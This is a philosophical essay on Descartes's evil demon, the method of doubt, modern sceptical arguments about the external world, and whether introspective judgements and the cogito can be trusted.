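# Descartes's demon and whether inner experience can be trusted

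## Descartes's method of doubt and the demon

Descartes's demon is an imaginary being of the utmost power and cunning who does all he can to deceive his victim. René Descartes (1596–1650), the French philosopher and mathematician, introduced him in 1641 to find out which beliefs nobody could have any reason to doubt. If the demon existed, the sky, the ground and your own hands could all be illusions he created. This is an example of what philosophers call a sceptical hypothesis, a scenario in which everything seems as it does now but a whole class of our beliefs is false.

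Descartes concluded that even the demon could not deceive him about his own existence, or about how things seemed to him. The second claim has long been influential because it makes inner experience something each person can know, whatever the outside world is like. Some philosophers think the demon could deceive us about inner experience too, and psychologists have collected actual cases in which people seem to be wrong about their own experience.

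### What Descartes wanted from doubt

Descartes begins *Meditations on First Philosophy* by observing that he had believed many false things since childhood and had built other beliefs on them. To establish anything lasting in the sciences, he would have to tear down the whole structure once in his life and start again from the foundations. The book consists of six "meditations" written in the first person, a form Descartes borrowed from the spiritual exercises of the Jesuit schools. He hoped that each reader would take the place of the "I", whom commentators therefore call the meditator.

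Descartes was not a sceptic himself. His main opponents were the Aristotelian philosophers of the universities, who held that knowledge begins with the senses. Leitz (2022) argues in *The Genealogy of Demonology* that Descartes attributed their view to childhood habit, and so wanted something stronger than a counter-argument to loosen it. Descartes used doubt for this purpose. In his synopsis of the *Meditations*, he says that doubt frees us from prejudice, draws the mind away from the senses, and leaves us unable to doubt whatever we later find to be true.

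Descartes resolves to withhold assent from any belief that is not completely certain, just as he would from one that is plainly false. To set a belief aside, he needs only a reason to doubt it, however slight, not proof that it is false. He also does not have to examine his beliefs one at a time, because he can challenge the principles they rest on.

Newman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, collects two comparisons from Descartes's replies to his critics that explain why he throws out so many beliefs. An architect who wants a stable house on sandy ground digs out the sand until he reaches rock or clay. And a man who fears that some of the apples in his basket are rotten does best to tip them all out and put back only the sound ones, because one bad apple can spoil the rest. Similarly, a single false belief among the foundations would damage the beliefs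 built on them.

The philosopher Pierre Gassendi, who wrote one of the sets of objections that Descartes printed with the book, found this excessive. He thought Descartes could have said briefly that he regarded his earlier knowledge as uncertain. Treating it all as false seemed to Gassendi to replace an old prejudice with a new one. Descartes answered that nobody gets rid of a lifetime's errors with a short announcement. Two centuries later, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that we cannot doubt everything simply by following a maxim, and that a philosopher who professes to doubt what he still believes at heart is only pretending.

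Descartes has a fair answer to the complaint about maxims, since he gives reasons for doubt at every stage. He more or less agrees with Peirce on the charge of pretending. He says that no sane person has seriously doubted that there is a world or that people have bodies, and he thinks a man who starved because his food might be poisoned would be mad. He uses doubt to test beliefs while he is looking for foundations. A belief that fails the test may still be true and sensible to hold.

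### The stages of doubt

Descartes begins with the senses, from which he had taken nearly everything he believed. They sometimes deceive us about things that are very small or far away, and he thinks it unwise to trust completely anything that has deceived us even once. This casts doubt on what someone sees at a distance or in bad light, but not on his belief that he is now sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. He says that to doubt this, he would have to be like the madmen who insist that they are kings or that their bodies are made of glass.

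Then he remembers that he dreams. He has often been convinced that he was sitting dressed by the fire when he was lying undressed in bed. He protests that what he perceives now is too distinct for a dream, recalls that similar thoughts have fooled him in his sleep, and concludes that no certain signs separate waking from sleeping. With that he loses every particular belief about his surroundings and his body, and also physics, astronomy and medicine, which study composite things. (He returns to the problem, and claims to solve it, at the end of the Sixth Meditation.)

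Commentators disagree about how the dream argument works. On the usual reading, it relies on the claim that some dreams are as vivid as waking life. Leitz suggests that Descartes's "similar thoughts" are the dreamer's own assurances that the experience is too vivid to be a dream. If so, the dreamer is mistaken about how distinct his experience is, and the First Meditation would contain a mistake about inner experience, though Descartes does not remark on it. Newman finds a further dream doubt in the later Meditations, and admits that most interpreters do not. According to this doubt, even if I am awake now, some unknown faculty of my own mind might be producing my waking experiences, as I suppose it produces my dreams, and there might be no external world.

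The possibility that he is dreaming does not lead Descartes to doubt everything. He reasons that dream images, like paintings, must have real ingredients. A painter who invents a siren has to assemble her from the parts of real animals, and even a wholly invented picture needs real colours. The ingredients of dream images include extension, shape, number, place and time. Arithmetic and geometry deal only with things as simple as these and depend little on whether they exist in nature. Two and three make five, and a square has four sides, whether he is awake or asleep.

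The possibility of a deceiving God casts doubt on these beliefs as well. Descartes had long believed that an all-powerful God created him. Such a God could have arranged that there is no earth, no sky and no extended thing, while making it all appear just as it does now. Other people make mistakes about things they think they know perfectly, so Descartes might go wrong every time he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square. He argues that God's goodness does not rule this out, because if it were incompatible with constant deception, it should also be incompatible with occasional deception, and he is plainly deceived on occasion.

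Some readers would rather deny that such a powerful God exists. Descartes replies that this only strengthens the doubt. If he came from fate, chance, or a long chain of causes, then the less powerful his origin, the more likely he is to be so defective that he is always wrong. He finally admits that all his former beliefs are open to doubt.

Leitz and Newman differ on how someone could be wrong about the sum of two and three. Leitz points to letters of 1630 in which Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne that mathematical truths depend on God's will, as a country's laws depend on its king. A God with a different will might then have made them otherwise. Newman attributes the possible error to the person doing the sum, since every answer from a defective calculator is suspect, however obvious it looks. Newman's reading better fits the version of the doubt without God, because chance could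 produce a mind that adds badly but could not change what two and three add up to.

### What the demon is for

Descartes has already called all his former beliefs into doubt by the time he introduces the demon. He introduces it because the old beliefs keep coming back. They are familiar and, he says, very probable, so it is more reasonable to believe them than to deny them. As long as he sees them that way, he will go on relying on them. He therefore decides to deceive himself for a while and pretend that they are all false, as if adding weight to the lighter pan of a scale. He will suppose that a malicious demon has spent all its energy on deceiving him, that sky, air, earth, colours, shapes and sounds are the illusions of dreams, and that he has no hands, eyes, flesh or blood. He finds this hard work, and compares himself to a prisoner who dreams that he is free, begins to suspect that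 he is asleep, and is afraid to wake.

The thought of a deceiving God, or of having a blind and feeble origin, gives Descartes a reason to doubt. The demon adds no further reason, but picturing it helps him keep the doubt from fading.

Scholars dispute whether the deceiving God and the demon are two different beings. Newman thinks they are the same, since both combine supreme power with a lack of goodness. Leitz thinks they are different, and observes that mathematics is missing from the list of things in doubt once Descartes introduces the demon. When Descartes returns to the doubt about mathematics in the Third Meditation, he speaks of God and not of the demon. Leitz also cites a conversation that a visitor named Burman wrote up four days later, in which Descartes allows that some might call the demon superfluous, though this is a paraphrase at best. Leitz seems to be right that the list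 is shorter, but the omission is weak evidence that Descartes meant the demon to be less powerful, since he describes the demon in Latin as *summe potentem*, powerful in the highest degree.

What the demon could do to inner experience depends on how powerful he is. A demon who only feeds false appearances to the senses leaves his victim free to judge those appearances correctly, but one who can make his victim miscount the sides of a square interferes with judgement. The stronger demon is the one to worry about when asking whether inner experience can be trusted, and he needs the powers that the First Meditation gives to the deceiving God.

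### Earlier deceivers

Leitz traces two lines of predecessors to Descartes. One runs through the medieval universities, where theologians held that God can do directly whatever he ordinarily does through natural causes. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan, applied this to perception. When I look at a tree, the tree causes my perception of it, so God could destroy the tree and keep the perception going. Ockham drew no sceptical conclusion, because he was describing what God has the power to do, leaving aside what God wills, and he did not think God would ever do it. He also held, more strangely, that a perception preserved in this way could lead to the true judgement that the tree does not exist.

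In Paris, John of Mirecourt used the possibility of divine deception to distinguish two grades of certainty. He held that anyone who understands the principle that contradictory statements are never both true cannot doubt it. No one is that certain that anything other than themselves exists, he argued, because God could arrange things so that we misjudge what is out there. However, he denied that God could by himself plant an error directly in the soul.

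Nicholas of Autrecourt, also in Paris, went furthest. Bernard of Arezzo had accepted that God can make us perceive things that do not exist. Autrecourt replied that Bernard therefore could not be certain of the objects of his senses, or of his own acts, such as that he was seeing or hearing. He reasoned that Bernard took our awareness of our own acts to be less clear than our perception of objects, and that if the clearer gives no certainty, the less clear cannot either. Leitz calls this last principle dubious, and it is, since a dim awareness of one thing may be more certain than a vivid awareness of another. Autrecourt meant the result as an absurdity that refuted Bernard, but he had still used the possibility of a deceiving God to challenge the certainty of inner experience three centuries before the *Meditations*.

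The other line comes from books of devotion. *The Interior Castle*, by the sixteenth-century Spanish nun and saint Teresa of Ávila, is a guide to the soul in which demons mislead the meditator with false beliefs, for instance that public honour is valuable. The meditator escapes them by turning inwards. Teresa's devil can put images in the imagination, but he does not know our thoughts and cannot counterfeit the peace that accompanies the soul's longing for God. The historian Christia Mercer argues that Descartes took much of his strategy from Teresa. Leitz accepts that Descartes probably owed the device of a demon who troubles a meditator to books like hers, but points out that Teresa's demons are real, whereas his is a supposition, and that the idea of a deceiving God came from the universities.

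### What the First Meditation leaves alone

Descartes doubts whether a square has four sides, but not how things seem to him. When he imagines that God has made no earth and no sky, he supposes that everything still appears to him exactly as it does now. The demon also deceives him through appearances, and Descartes takes for granted that he has them. In the Third Meditation, he says he was wrong to assume that the earth and stars were as he perceived them, but adds, in the translation that Newman quotes, "I am not denying that these ideas occur within me".

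The First Meditation gives no argument for exempting judgements about how things seem from doubt. The exemption comes from the design of the thought experiment, since a sceptical hypothesis must leave appearances unchanged to be undetectable. But Descartes's reasons for doubting arithmetic may also apply to these judgements. He worries that he may go wrong in adding two and three, or in something even simpler, if anything simpler can be imagined. The same possibly defective mind judges how things seem to him.

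Having a toothache, believing that one has it and saying so are different things. The ache is an *experience*, which means that there is something it is like to have it. Philosophers call this felt side of the mind phenomenology. The belief that one has a toothache is an *introspective judgement*, and the sentence "my tooth hurts", said to a dentist, is an *introspective report*. A man absorbed in a quarrel may have the ache without forming a belief about it, and a child who wants to stay at home may say the sentence without having the ache or the belief. The condition of the tooth is a separate matter. If the dentist finds nothing wrong with it, the patient may have been mistaken about the tooth but still right to believe that he was in pain.

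The belief is introspective because of how the patient arrives at it. *Introspection* is the way or ways of learning about one's own current mind that nobody else can use to learn about it. Schwitzgebel's *Introspection* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three minimal conditions. The process must aim at judgements about a mind, not the world outside it; the mind must be one's own; and the state must be current or only just past. Someone who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have learned it the same way. Philosophers disagree about further conditions, such as whether introspection has to detect a state that was already there.

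### Infallible, indubitable, reliable

People who say that we cannot be wrong about our own minds may mean any of three things. A kind of judgement is *infallible* if judgements of that kind cannot be false when someone makes them. A belief is *indubitable* if nobody can find even a slight reason to doubt it. A method is *reliable* if the judgements it produces are mostly true.

Descartes seeks indubitability, which requires more than an absence of doubt. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, Newman points out that a person could avoid doubting a belief by never thinking about it. Descartes says that such a person can still come to doubt the belief later, when someone else raises the doubt.

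A belief can have some of the three properties and lack others. A schoolboy's belief in a theorem of arithmetic cannot be false, but he has a reason to doubt it if he often miscalculates. Descartes considers a belief that we could never have reason to doubt but that might appear false to God or an angel, and asks why this should bother us. My memory of this morning's breakfast is reliable, but it could be wrong, and the demon gives me a reason to doubt it.

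Few philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a simple counterexample in which Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it. Because Kate relied on testimony, a defender of infallibility can still make the narrower claim that *introspective* judgements are infallible. Descartes was more careful on this point than his reputation suggests. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he wrote that we can perceive our sensations clearly if our judgements about them include no more than we are inwardly aware of, and he called this rule very difficult to follow.

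In *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, Silins tests the narrower claim with a story that philosophers credit to Rogers Albritton. Members of a college fraternity show a new student a razor, blindfold him, tell him they will draw it across his throat, and touch him with an icicle. He cries out, believing for a split second that he is in pain, and then decides that the sensation is one of cold. A defender of infallibility can answer that his belief was not introspective, because it rested on what the others had told him. Silins replies with a more reflective student, who also judges, by introspection, that he formed his belief by introspection. At least one of his two judgements must then be both introspective and false. This reply assumes that people can tell by introspection whether they are introspecting, which some philosophers deny. If Silins is right, introspection is not infallible, but it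 may still be right nearly all the time.

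## The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Descartes used the demon to find out what is certain. Philosophers now mostly use the demon, or a modern stand-in such as a scientist who feeds false experiences to a brain in a vat, to ask whether we know anything about the world around us. Salow (2026) observes in *Skepticism and Fallibilism* that epistemologists usually assume scepticism is false and debate where the arguments for it go wrong.

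### The argument

Thorpe (2022), in *External world scepticism and self scepticism*, describes an evil demon who destroys the external world, including my body, but ensures that I and my thoughts carry on exactly as they would have done. By "thoughts" he means all my mental states, experiences included. Suppose it would have rained today. In the demon's scenario there is no rain, but I still have the sights, sounds and smells of rain, and I still believe that it is raining. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

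1. If I know that I have hands, I know that the demon scenario is false.
2. I do not know that the demon scenario is false.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The same argument works against any other belief that I know to be incompatible with the scenario, and most of my beliefs about the world are of this kind. The argument does not work against my belief that I exist, because I exist in the scenario too.

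The first premise rests on *closure*, the principle that if you know something, and know that it rules out a second thing, then you know the second thing is false. For example, if you know that today is Tuesday, and that this rules out its being Wednesday, you know that it is not Wednesday. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, points out that the principle needs qualifying, because a person could know both facts and never put them together. He limits it to people who believe the conclusion because they see that it follows. The sceptic can accept this limit, since I can easily see that if I have hands, no demon has destroyed my body.

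To support the second premise, the sceptic challenges me to give a reason to think the scenario is false. Thorpe presents this as a dilemma. If I appeal to experience, I have given no such reason, because my experience would be the same in the scenario. If I appeal to reason alone, I have to show that the scenario is impossible, but it seems possible. Thorpe finds hardly anyone who has tried to show that it is impossible, except perhaps Descartes, who argued that a God who necessarily exists would not allow such a deception.

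### How probable is the demon?

Suppose that, before taking my experience into account, I give the demon hypothesis (D) a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the hypothesis of an ordinary world (W) the remaining 999 in 1,000. Suppose also that both hypotheses predict my experience (E) with certainty. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the demon:

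P(D given E) = (1 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.999) = 0.001

The probability stays at 1 in 1,000. If I had started at 1 in 2 or 1 in a billion, it would have stayed there too, and another forty years of the same sort of experience would not change it.

My experience does not favour the ordinary world over the demon, so all my confidence in the ordinary world comes from the probabilities I started with, and the sceptic can ask what entitles me to those. But the calculation does not make the demon likely, because it leaves the ordinary world 999 times more probable, as I assumed at the start.

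Smith gives a simpler case of the same kind in *Underdetermination and Closure*. I throw a fair die and it lands out of sight. What I can see is consistent with its having landed on six or on another number, but I have better reason to believe that it didn't land on six. Two hypotheses can therefore both fit my experience without being equally well supported. The comparison is limited, because I know a good deal about how dice fall, but nobody has similar evidence about how often demons destroy worlds.

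The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, but some philosophers do estimate such probabilities. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel gives about 1% credence to all radically sceptical scenarios combined, including dreaming, being a brain in a vat, and having come into existence a few moments ago.

### No certainty, no knowledge, no justification

The demon argument works most easily against certainty. As long as the demon is possible, I have a slight reason to doubt that I have hands, and the sceptic can show this without closure. Descartes thought that some beliefs short of certainty still had value. Newman's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that an atheist can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. Descartes denied only that this awareness was *scientia*, the strict knowledge he sought, because an atheist cannot be sure he is not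 deceived about what seems most evident to him.

Thorpe's argument has the stronger conclusion that I do not *know* I have hands. Most philosophers think that people can know things without ruling out every possibility of error, so a sceptic needs a further argument to get from "not certain" to "not known". Smith thinks that many people who find the second premise obvious have missed this. They say that I cannot know there is no deception, because everything would seem the same if there were. If they mean that I can never know something when my experience is consistent with its being false, then I can know only facts about my own current experience. That would already be scepticism, so the argument would not need closure.

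Smith also considers a weaker principle, that I cannot know a hypothesis to be false if it *entails* exactly the experience I have. Under this principle I can still know that I have hands, because merely lacking hands does not entail that I seem to see them, but I cannot know that no demon is giving me exactly this experience. Smith finds the principle contentious, and adds that anyone who accepts it can avoid scepticism by rejecting closure.

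A high probability does not show that I have knowledge either. If I hold one ticket in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that I will lose is 0.999, the same as the probability of the ordinary world in the example. Yet Alspector-Kelly reports that philosophers widely agree that I do not know I will lose until the draw. The sceptic can say that, in the same way, I do not know that no demon is deceiving me.

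But I am clearly *justified* in expecting to lose the lottery. To show that I am not even justified in believing that I have hands, the sceptic would have to show that I have no good reason to think the demon improbable. This is much harder to accept than the loss of certainty. Many philosophers think that even the demon's victim would be justified in her beliefs, since things seem to her just as they seem to us.

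### Can closure fail?

Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske, the American philosophers who started the modern debate about closure, rejected the first premise. Nozick proposed that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false, a condition called *sensitivity*. My belief that I have hands meets this condition, because if I had lost them, say in a car accident, I would have noticed. My belief that there is no demon does not meet it, because I would still believe that if there were one. On Nozick's view, then, I know that I have hands but not that there is no demon.

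In Dretske's best-known example, you see a striped animal in a zoo's zebra enclosure and know that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a cleverly painted mule. But you have not washed the animal or tested its DNA, and a painted mule would look the same. Dretske concluded that you know it is a zebra without knowing that it is not a painted mule.

Vogel argues that even the strongest apparent counterexamples to closure fail, including the painted mule case. A visitor may well have reason to think that zoos seldom paint mules, in which case she knows both that the animal is a zebra and that it is not a painted mule. My background information gives me no similar reason to rule out the demon, since he would have faked that information too.

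Sensitivity itself looks too strict. In *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, Leite (2009) imagines a man looking at a twenty-foot pole. Surely he knows that it is more than ten feet tall. But the pole is in two sections, and if it were not more than ten feet tall, it would be nine and a half. Because he is bad at judging heights, he would still believe it was more than ten. His belief is therefore not sensitive, yet he still seems to know.

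Rejecting closure also commits people to saying strange things, for instance that they know they have hands but do not know whether they are handless brains in vats. Alspector-Kelly shows that it also creates problems for other principles about knowledge. If I know that I have hands, it seems that I also know that either I have hands or there is no demon. Because having hands rules out the demon, this "either-or" statement is true in exactly the same circumstances as "there is no demon". Someone who wants to stop me reaching that conclusion must deny either that I can know the "either-or" statement in this way or that I can infer a logically equivalent statement from it. Both denials are hard to believe. Nozick and Dretske may still be right, but the second premise is the better place to look for a mistake.

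### Moore's hands

In 1939 the English philosopher G. E. Moore offered to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands and saying "here is one hand, and here is another". His reply can be applied to the demon by keeping the sceptic's first premise and arguing in the opposite direction: I know that I have hands, so I know that the demon scenario is false. Moore's followers add that we are more certain that we have hands than we are of any philosopher's premise. This may be a good reason to think the sceptic has made a mistake, but it does not show what the mistake is.

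Many people feel that Moore's proof is circular, and Wright (2025) shows why with an example in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?* You see that the town hall clock shows 10.51 and wonder whether it is right. You reason that it shows 10.51, so the time is 10.51, so the clock is accurate. This is absurd, because you could rely on the clock only if you already had some reason to trust it. Similarly, my experience of hands is a good reason to believe that I have them only if I can already assume that I am not in the demon's scenario.

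The philosopher James Pryor rejects this diagnosis. His view, *dogmatism*, is that when I seem to see a hand, that experience can justify me in believing there is a hand, even if I have no separate justification for ruling out the demon. This holds as long as I have no reason to suspect that something is wrong. White (2006) objects in *Problems for Dogmatism* that this view conflicts with the rules of probability.

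*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* illustrates the objection with an example. A table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light is either red (one chance in three) or white (two in three). The table will look red unless it is white and the light is white too. If it looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the probability that it is a white table under red light also rises, from 1/6 to 1/4. My experience has made it more likely that I am looking at a white table under red light, so it can hardly be my reason for thinking that I'm not. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, replies that dogmatism and probability do not really conflict. Even so, the example makes it hard to believe that Moore could have *learned* from his hands that there was no demon.

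Other philosophers say that I know there is no demon as long as I could not easily have been wrong about it. If the world is roughly as I think it is, there could not easily have been a demon, so my belief is safe from error. This lets me keep both the closure principle and my knowledge that I have hands. But the belief would be equally safe if I had got it from an astrologer, and that does not sound like a way of knowing.

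### Is the ordinary world a better explanation?

Some philosophers reject the demon the way scientists reject a contrived theory. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that we are probably not brains in vats. The bare hypothesis that someone is deceiving me predicts very little, because a deceiver could have given me any experience, including chaos.

The sceptic can add that this demon wants me to have exactly the experience I do have. Huemer replies, in a post on the economics site Econlib, that this addition makes the hypothesis fit the evidence better but lowers its prior probability by at least as much. Suppose the demon's prior probability is again 1 in 1,000, and there is only a one in ten chance that he would choose to give me experiences of an orderly world like this one. After I take my experience into account, his probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.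 If the sceptic specifies from the start that the demon wants an orderly world, the hypothesis predicts my experience perfectly, but its prior probability is now 1 in 10,000, so the result is the same.

Thorpe's scenario is of this specified kind, since his demon copies the experiences I would have had. That explains why the probability did not change in the first calculation, and why 1 in 1,000 may have been too high a probability for the demon. Thorpe doubts that the appeal to explanation succeeds, because it is hard to state a plausible principle of good explanation that rules out the demon. A sceptic can always ask why the world should fit the kinds of explanation we prefer. Still, the appeal to explanation seems to be the best answer to someone who says that I have no justification for believing that I have hands. It is less clear that it gives me *knowledge*, because the lottery player's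 belief that her ticket will lose is also highly probable.

### Putnam's brains in vats

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is false whenever anyone considers it. He thought that a word can refer to a thing only if its users have the right sort of causal connection with that thing. A brain that has always been in a vat lacks that connection with real vats, so its word "vat" does not refer to them. At most it refers to something in the brain's own experience, or in the machine that produces that experience. The thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false when such a brain thinks it, and it is also false when anyone else does.

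Putnam's argument does not work against Thorpe's demon, who destroys a world that already existed. I could have learned the word "hand" from real hands that the demon destroyed last night. The argument is hard to use even against a lifelong deception, because to conclude that I am not in a vat, I need to know that my word "vat" refers to vats, and the sceptic will ask how I know that. Smith adds that theories of this kind could at best secure some very general facts about the world, leaving scepticism about nearly everything else in place.

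### Do ordinary standards support the sceptic?

Sceptics usually say that they only apply standards we already accept. Leite disagrees. He starts from what we ordinarily believe, including that there are no evil demons. Given those beliefs, the second premise looks simply wrong, like the claim that it is not yet the year 2000.

Leite denies the sceptic's premise that I would have the same evidence if there were a demon. He holds that my evidence includes the fact that there are no demons. If there were one, I would not have that evidence, although I would think I had it. He compares this to a drunk man who slurs his words but is convinced that he speaks clearly. The man's mistake when drunk does not prevent him from having good evidence, when sober, that he is not slurring.

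Leite also thinks that people infer too much from closure. It implies that if I know I have hands, I also know that there is no demon, but not that I must know this first. A professor may be unable to know either that she belongs to the graduate faculty or that she may sit on dissertation committees without knowing the other, but she doesn't have to know either one first. If I had to know in advance that everything incompatible with my beliefs was false, I could never learn anything by deduction.

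Wright replies that ordinary thought contains standards as well as beliefs, and that the sceptic sets the two against each other. Repeating the beliefs in response is like answering Zeno, the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible, by saying that things obviously move. Wright also shifts the question from what I know to what I am in a position to *claim* to know. If I glance at my watch and claim to know the time, I cannot have an open mind about whether the watch has stopped, or about whether there is a world that my senses can reveal. But I cannot use my senses to justify assuming that such a world exists. Wright concludes that all inquiry rests on assumptions that inquiry did not establish, though he thinks the sceptic is wrong to infer that we have no knowledge.

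Leite is right that closure alone does not require me to rule out the demon beforehand, and his reply seems good enough for someone who still holds all their ordinary beliefs. It does not help Descartes's meditator. He has decided to withhold assent from anything doubtful, so he cannot cite the absence of demons as evidence, and Wright's point applies fully to him.

### What the demon leaves in place

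Both sides of this debate take inner experience for granted. Thorpe's first demon destroys everything else but lets "I and my thoughts" carry on. The probability calculation uses my experience as evidence and assumes I am right about what that experience is. Even Immanuel Kant, who tried to prove from inner experience that things exist outside us, began with a person's awareness of his own existence in time.

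Sceptics assume that the demon leaves my inner experience unchanged so that I cannot detect the deception. But a demon who could also interfere with my memory and judgement could change my experience and make me believe it was the same as before.

The phrase "I and my thoughts carry on" assumes that there is a subject who has the thoughts. Thorpe then argues that I do not know I exist by imagining a demon who destroys that subject too. "Carry on" also assumes that a person has a series of experiences over time, that these experiences belong to one subject, and that the subject can know their order. We can call this the *continuity assumption*.

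Keeping my experience fixed also doesn't make me right about it. The blindfolded student who took the cold of an icicle for pain would make the same mistake if the demon had destroyed the icicle, the razor and his throat, and left him only the sensation.

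## What the demon cannot make false

At the start of the Second Meditation, Descartes feels as if he has fallen into a whirlpool and can neither touch the bottom nor swim to the surface. Archimedes claimed he could move the whole earth if he had one fixed point to work from. Descartes hopes to find something similar, a single belief that the demon cannot make false.

### "I am, I exist"

By now Descartes has persuaded himself that there is nothing in the world, no sky, no earth, no minds and no bodies. He asks whether he has also persuaded himself that he does not exist, and answers that he hasn't, because if he persuaded himself of something, he existed. He then supposes that the demon is constantly deceiving him. He must exist in that case too, since the demon needs someone to deceive. Descartes concludes that "I am, I exist" is necessarily true whenever he says or thinks it.

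Descartes claims that he cannot be wrong when he thinks he exists. He does not claim that he had to exist, since his parents might never have met. If I believe there is a sky, the demon can make that belief false by removing the sky and leaving me with the belief. But to make my belief that I exist false, he would have to remove me, and then it seems there would be no belief left to be false.

The famous wording "I think, therefore I am" comes from other books by Descartes, not the *Meditations*. Philosophers call the argument the *cogito*, from the Latin *cogito, ergo sum*. Newman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the argument has to be in the first person and the present tense. I cannot be certain in this way that Descartes is thinking, or that I was thinking last Tuesday. Descartes claims to be certain of his own existence only while he is thinking.

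Augustine had used a similar argument more than twelve hundred years earlier. In *The City of God* he imagined sceptics asking him, "What if you are mistaken?", and answered that if he was mistaken, he existed, because someone who does not exist cannot be mistaken. Descartes's contemporaries soon noticed the resemblance. Descartes replied to one of them that Augustine had gone on to look for an image of the Trinity in us, whereas he himself wanted to show that the "I" who thinks is not a body.

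Gassendi objected that Descartes could have inferred his existence from any other activity, as in "I walk, therefore I am". Descartes answered that he might only be dreaming that he walks, but he allowed "I seem to be walking, therefore I am", because seeming to walk is a kind of thinking.

### Inference or performance?

"Therefore" suggests that Descartes infers his existence from the fact that he thinks. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, in *Cogito, ergo sum* (1962), argued that this inference would beg the question. In logical notation, with *a* for "I" and *B* for "thinks", it relies on the principle

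B(a) ⊃ (∃x)(x = a)

or, in words, "if *a* thinks, then there is something that is *a*". Logicians can prove this in the usual systems, but only because those systems assume from the start that every name refers to something that exists. Anyone who writes "I think" as B(a) has therefore already assumed that he exists. Without that assumption, the principle fails. Hamlet thought about a great many things, but it does not follow that there was such a person.

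Hintikka makes the same complaint about another argument that Descartes might have used. If I am right to think that I exist, then I exist, and if I am wrong, I still exist, because nobody can be wrong without existing. Hintikka compares this with an argument that nobody would use to settle whether Homer existed. Homer was either a Greek or a barbarian, and he could not have been either without existing, so he must have existed.

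Hintikka proposes that the *cogito* is a *performance*. "De Gaulle does not exist" is a perfectly good sentence that a newspaper might print after his death. But if de Gaulle himself says it to people who know who he is, he defeats his own purpose, because his saying it shows them that it is false. Hintikka calls a sentence *existentially inconsistent* for a person to assert if adding "and that person exists" produces a contradiction. "I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent for anyone to assert. If I silently try to convince myself that I do not exist, I am both speaker and listener, and I fail for the same reason de Gaulle does. On this reading, I produce the certainty of my existence by thinking, as a musician produces music by playing, and it stops when I stop. Hintikka finds nearly the same idea in Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that nobody can think with assent that he does not exist,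 because in thinking something he perceives that he exists.

Hintikka's account explains well why Descartes says that "I exist" is true whenever he utters or conceives it. It fits less well with the sentences just before, where Descartes infers his existence from having persuaded himself of something or from being deceived by the demon. Hintikka accepts only one performance, the attempt to think that one does not exist, and expressly rules out willing and feeling. Newman takes Descartes to accept any kind of thinking, including willing and imagining.

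Descartes wrote that a person who says "I think, therefore I am" recognises his existence "by a simple intuition of the mind" rather than deducing it by a syllogism. Newman sees no conflict between this and reading the statement as an inference, because a person can find an inference self-evident. Most of us find it self-evident, for example, that "the streets are wet" follows from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "it is raining".

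I think Descartes used both the inference and the performance, and both leave open whether thinking requires a thinker. My thinking differs from Hamlet's because mine really occurs, and an inference can start from that fact. But to infer that I exist, I also have to assume that thinking which really occurs has a thinker. Likewise, the performance Hintikka describes, trying to think that I don't exist, defeats itself only if somebody performs it.

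### Cheap infallibility

A thought is *self-verifying* if thinking it makes it true. "I am thinking" is the standard example. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that such thoughts don't show we have an infallible way of looking into our own minds, because this kind of infallibility is easy to come by. "I'm speaking" is true whenever anyone says it aloud, "I'm holding two flags" is true whenever a sailor signals it in semaphore, and "This sentence has five words" is always true.

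None of these people has to look inward to get it right. The thought "I am thinking" is true whether someone arrives at it by careful introspection, by a bad argument, or because of a stroke. We therefore can't use the fact that it is always true to judge how good we are at finding out what is going on in our minds.

"I am thinking" does have an advantage over "I'm speaking". I might dream that I am saying "I'm speaking" while lying silent in bed. The sentence is true whenever it is spoken, but I have not spoken it, so my belief that I am speaking is false. I cannot be wrong about thinking in this way, because believing that I am thinking is itself thinking. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that nobody could be deceived into thinking that he thinks, because to be deceived is to have a false belief, and having a belief is a kind of thinking. This makes "I am thinking" a much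 better answer to the demon, but its certainty is still a matter of logic and does not depend on introspection.

Very few introspective judgements are self-verifying. Schwitzgebel accepts "I'm thinking of a pink elephant" as one, if we are generous about what counts as thinking of something. But I can be wrong when I think "I'm not angry" or "I have a detailed image of the Taj Mahal". I learn little about my experience even from the thought about the elephant, since it could be true whether I was picturing an elephant, saying the words silently to myself, or doing neither. Schwitzgebel suggests that "I am conscious" may be the one fact about our experience that we know infallibly, and adds that anyone satisfied with this must have modest hopes for introspection.

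### From "I exist" to "I seem to see a light"

Once he is sure that he exists, Descartes asks what he is. He reviews what he used to believe about himself and removes whatever he can doubt, including his face and hands, and eating and walking. Only thinking is left, so he concludes that he is, strictly speaking, a thinking thing. He explains that such a thing doubts, understands, affirms, denies and wills, and also imagines and perceives by the senses.

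The senses are a surprising entry on this list, because Descartes has just set sense perception aside as something that requires a body. He brings it back by separating the experience from its object. He may be asleep, so it may be false that he is seeing a light, hearing a noise and feeling heat. But he certainly *seems* to see, hear and grow warm, and he writes of this seeming, "This cannot be false". He adds that sensation, properly speaking, is just this seeming, which is a form of thinking.

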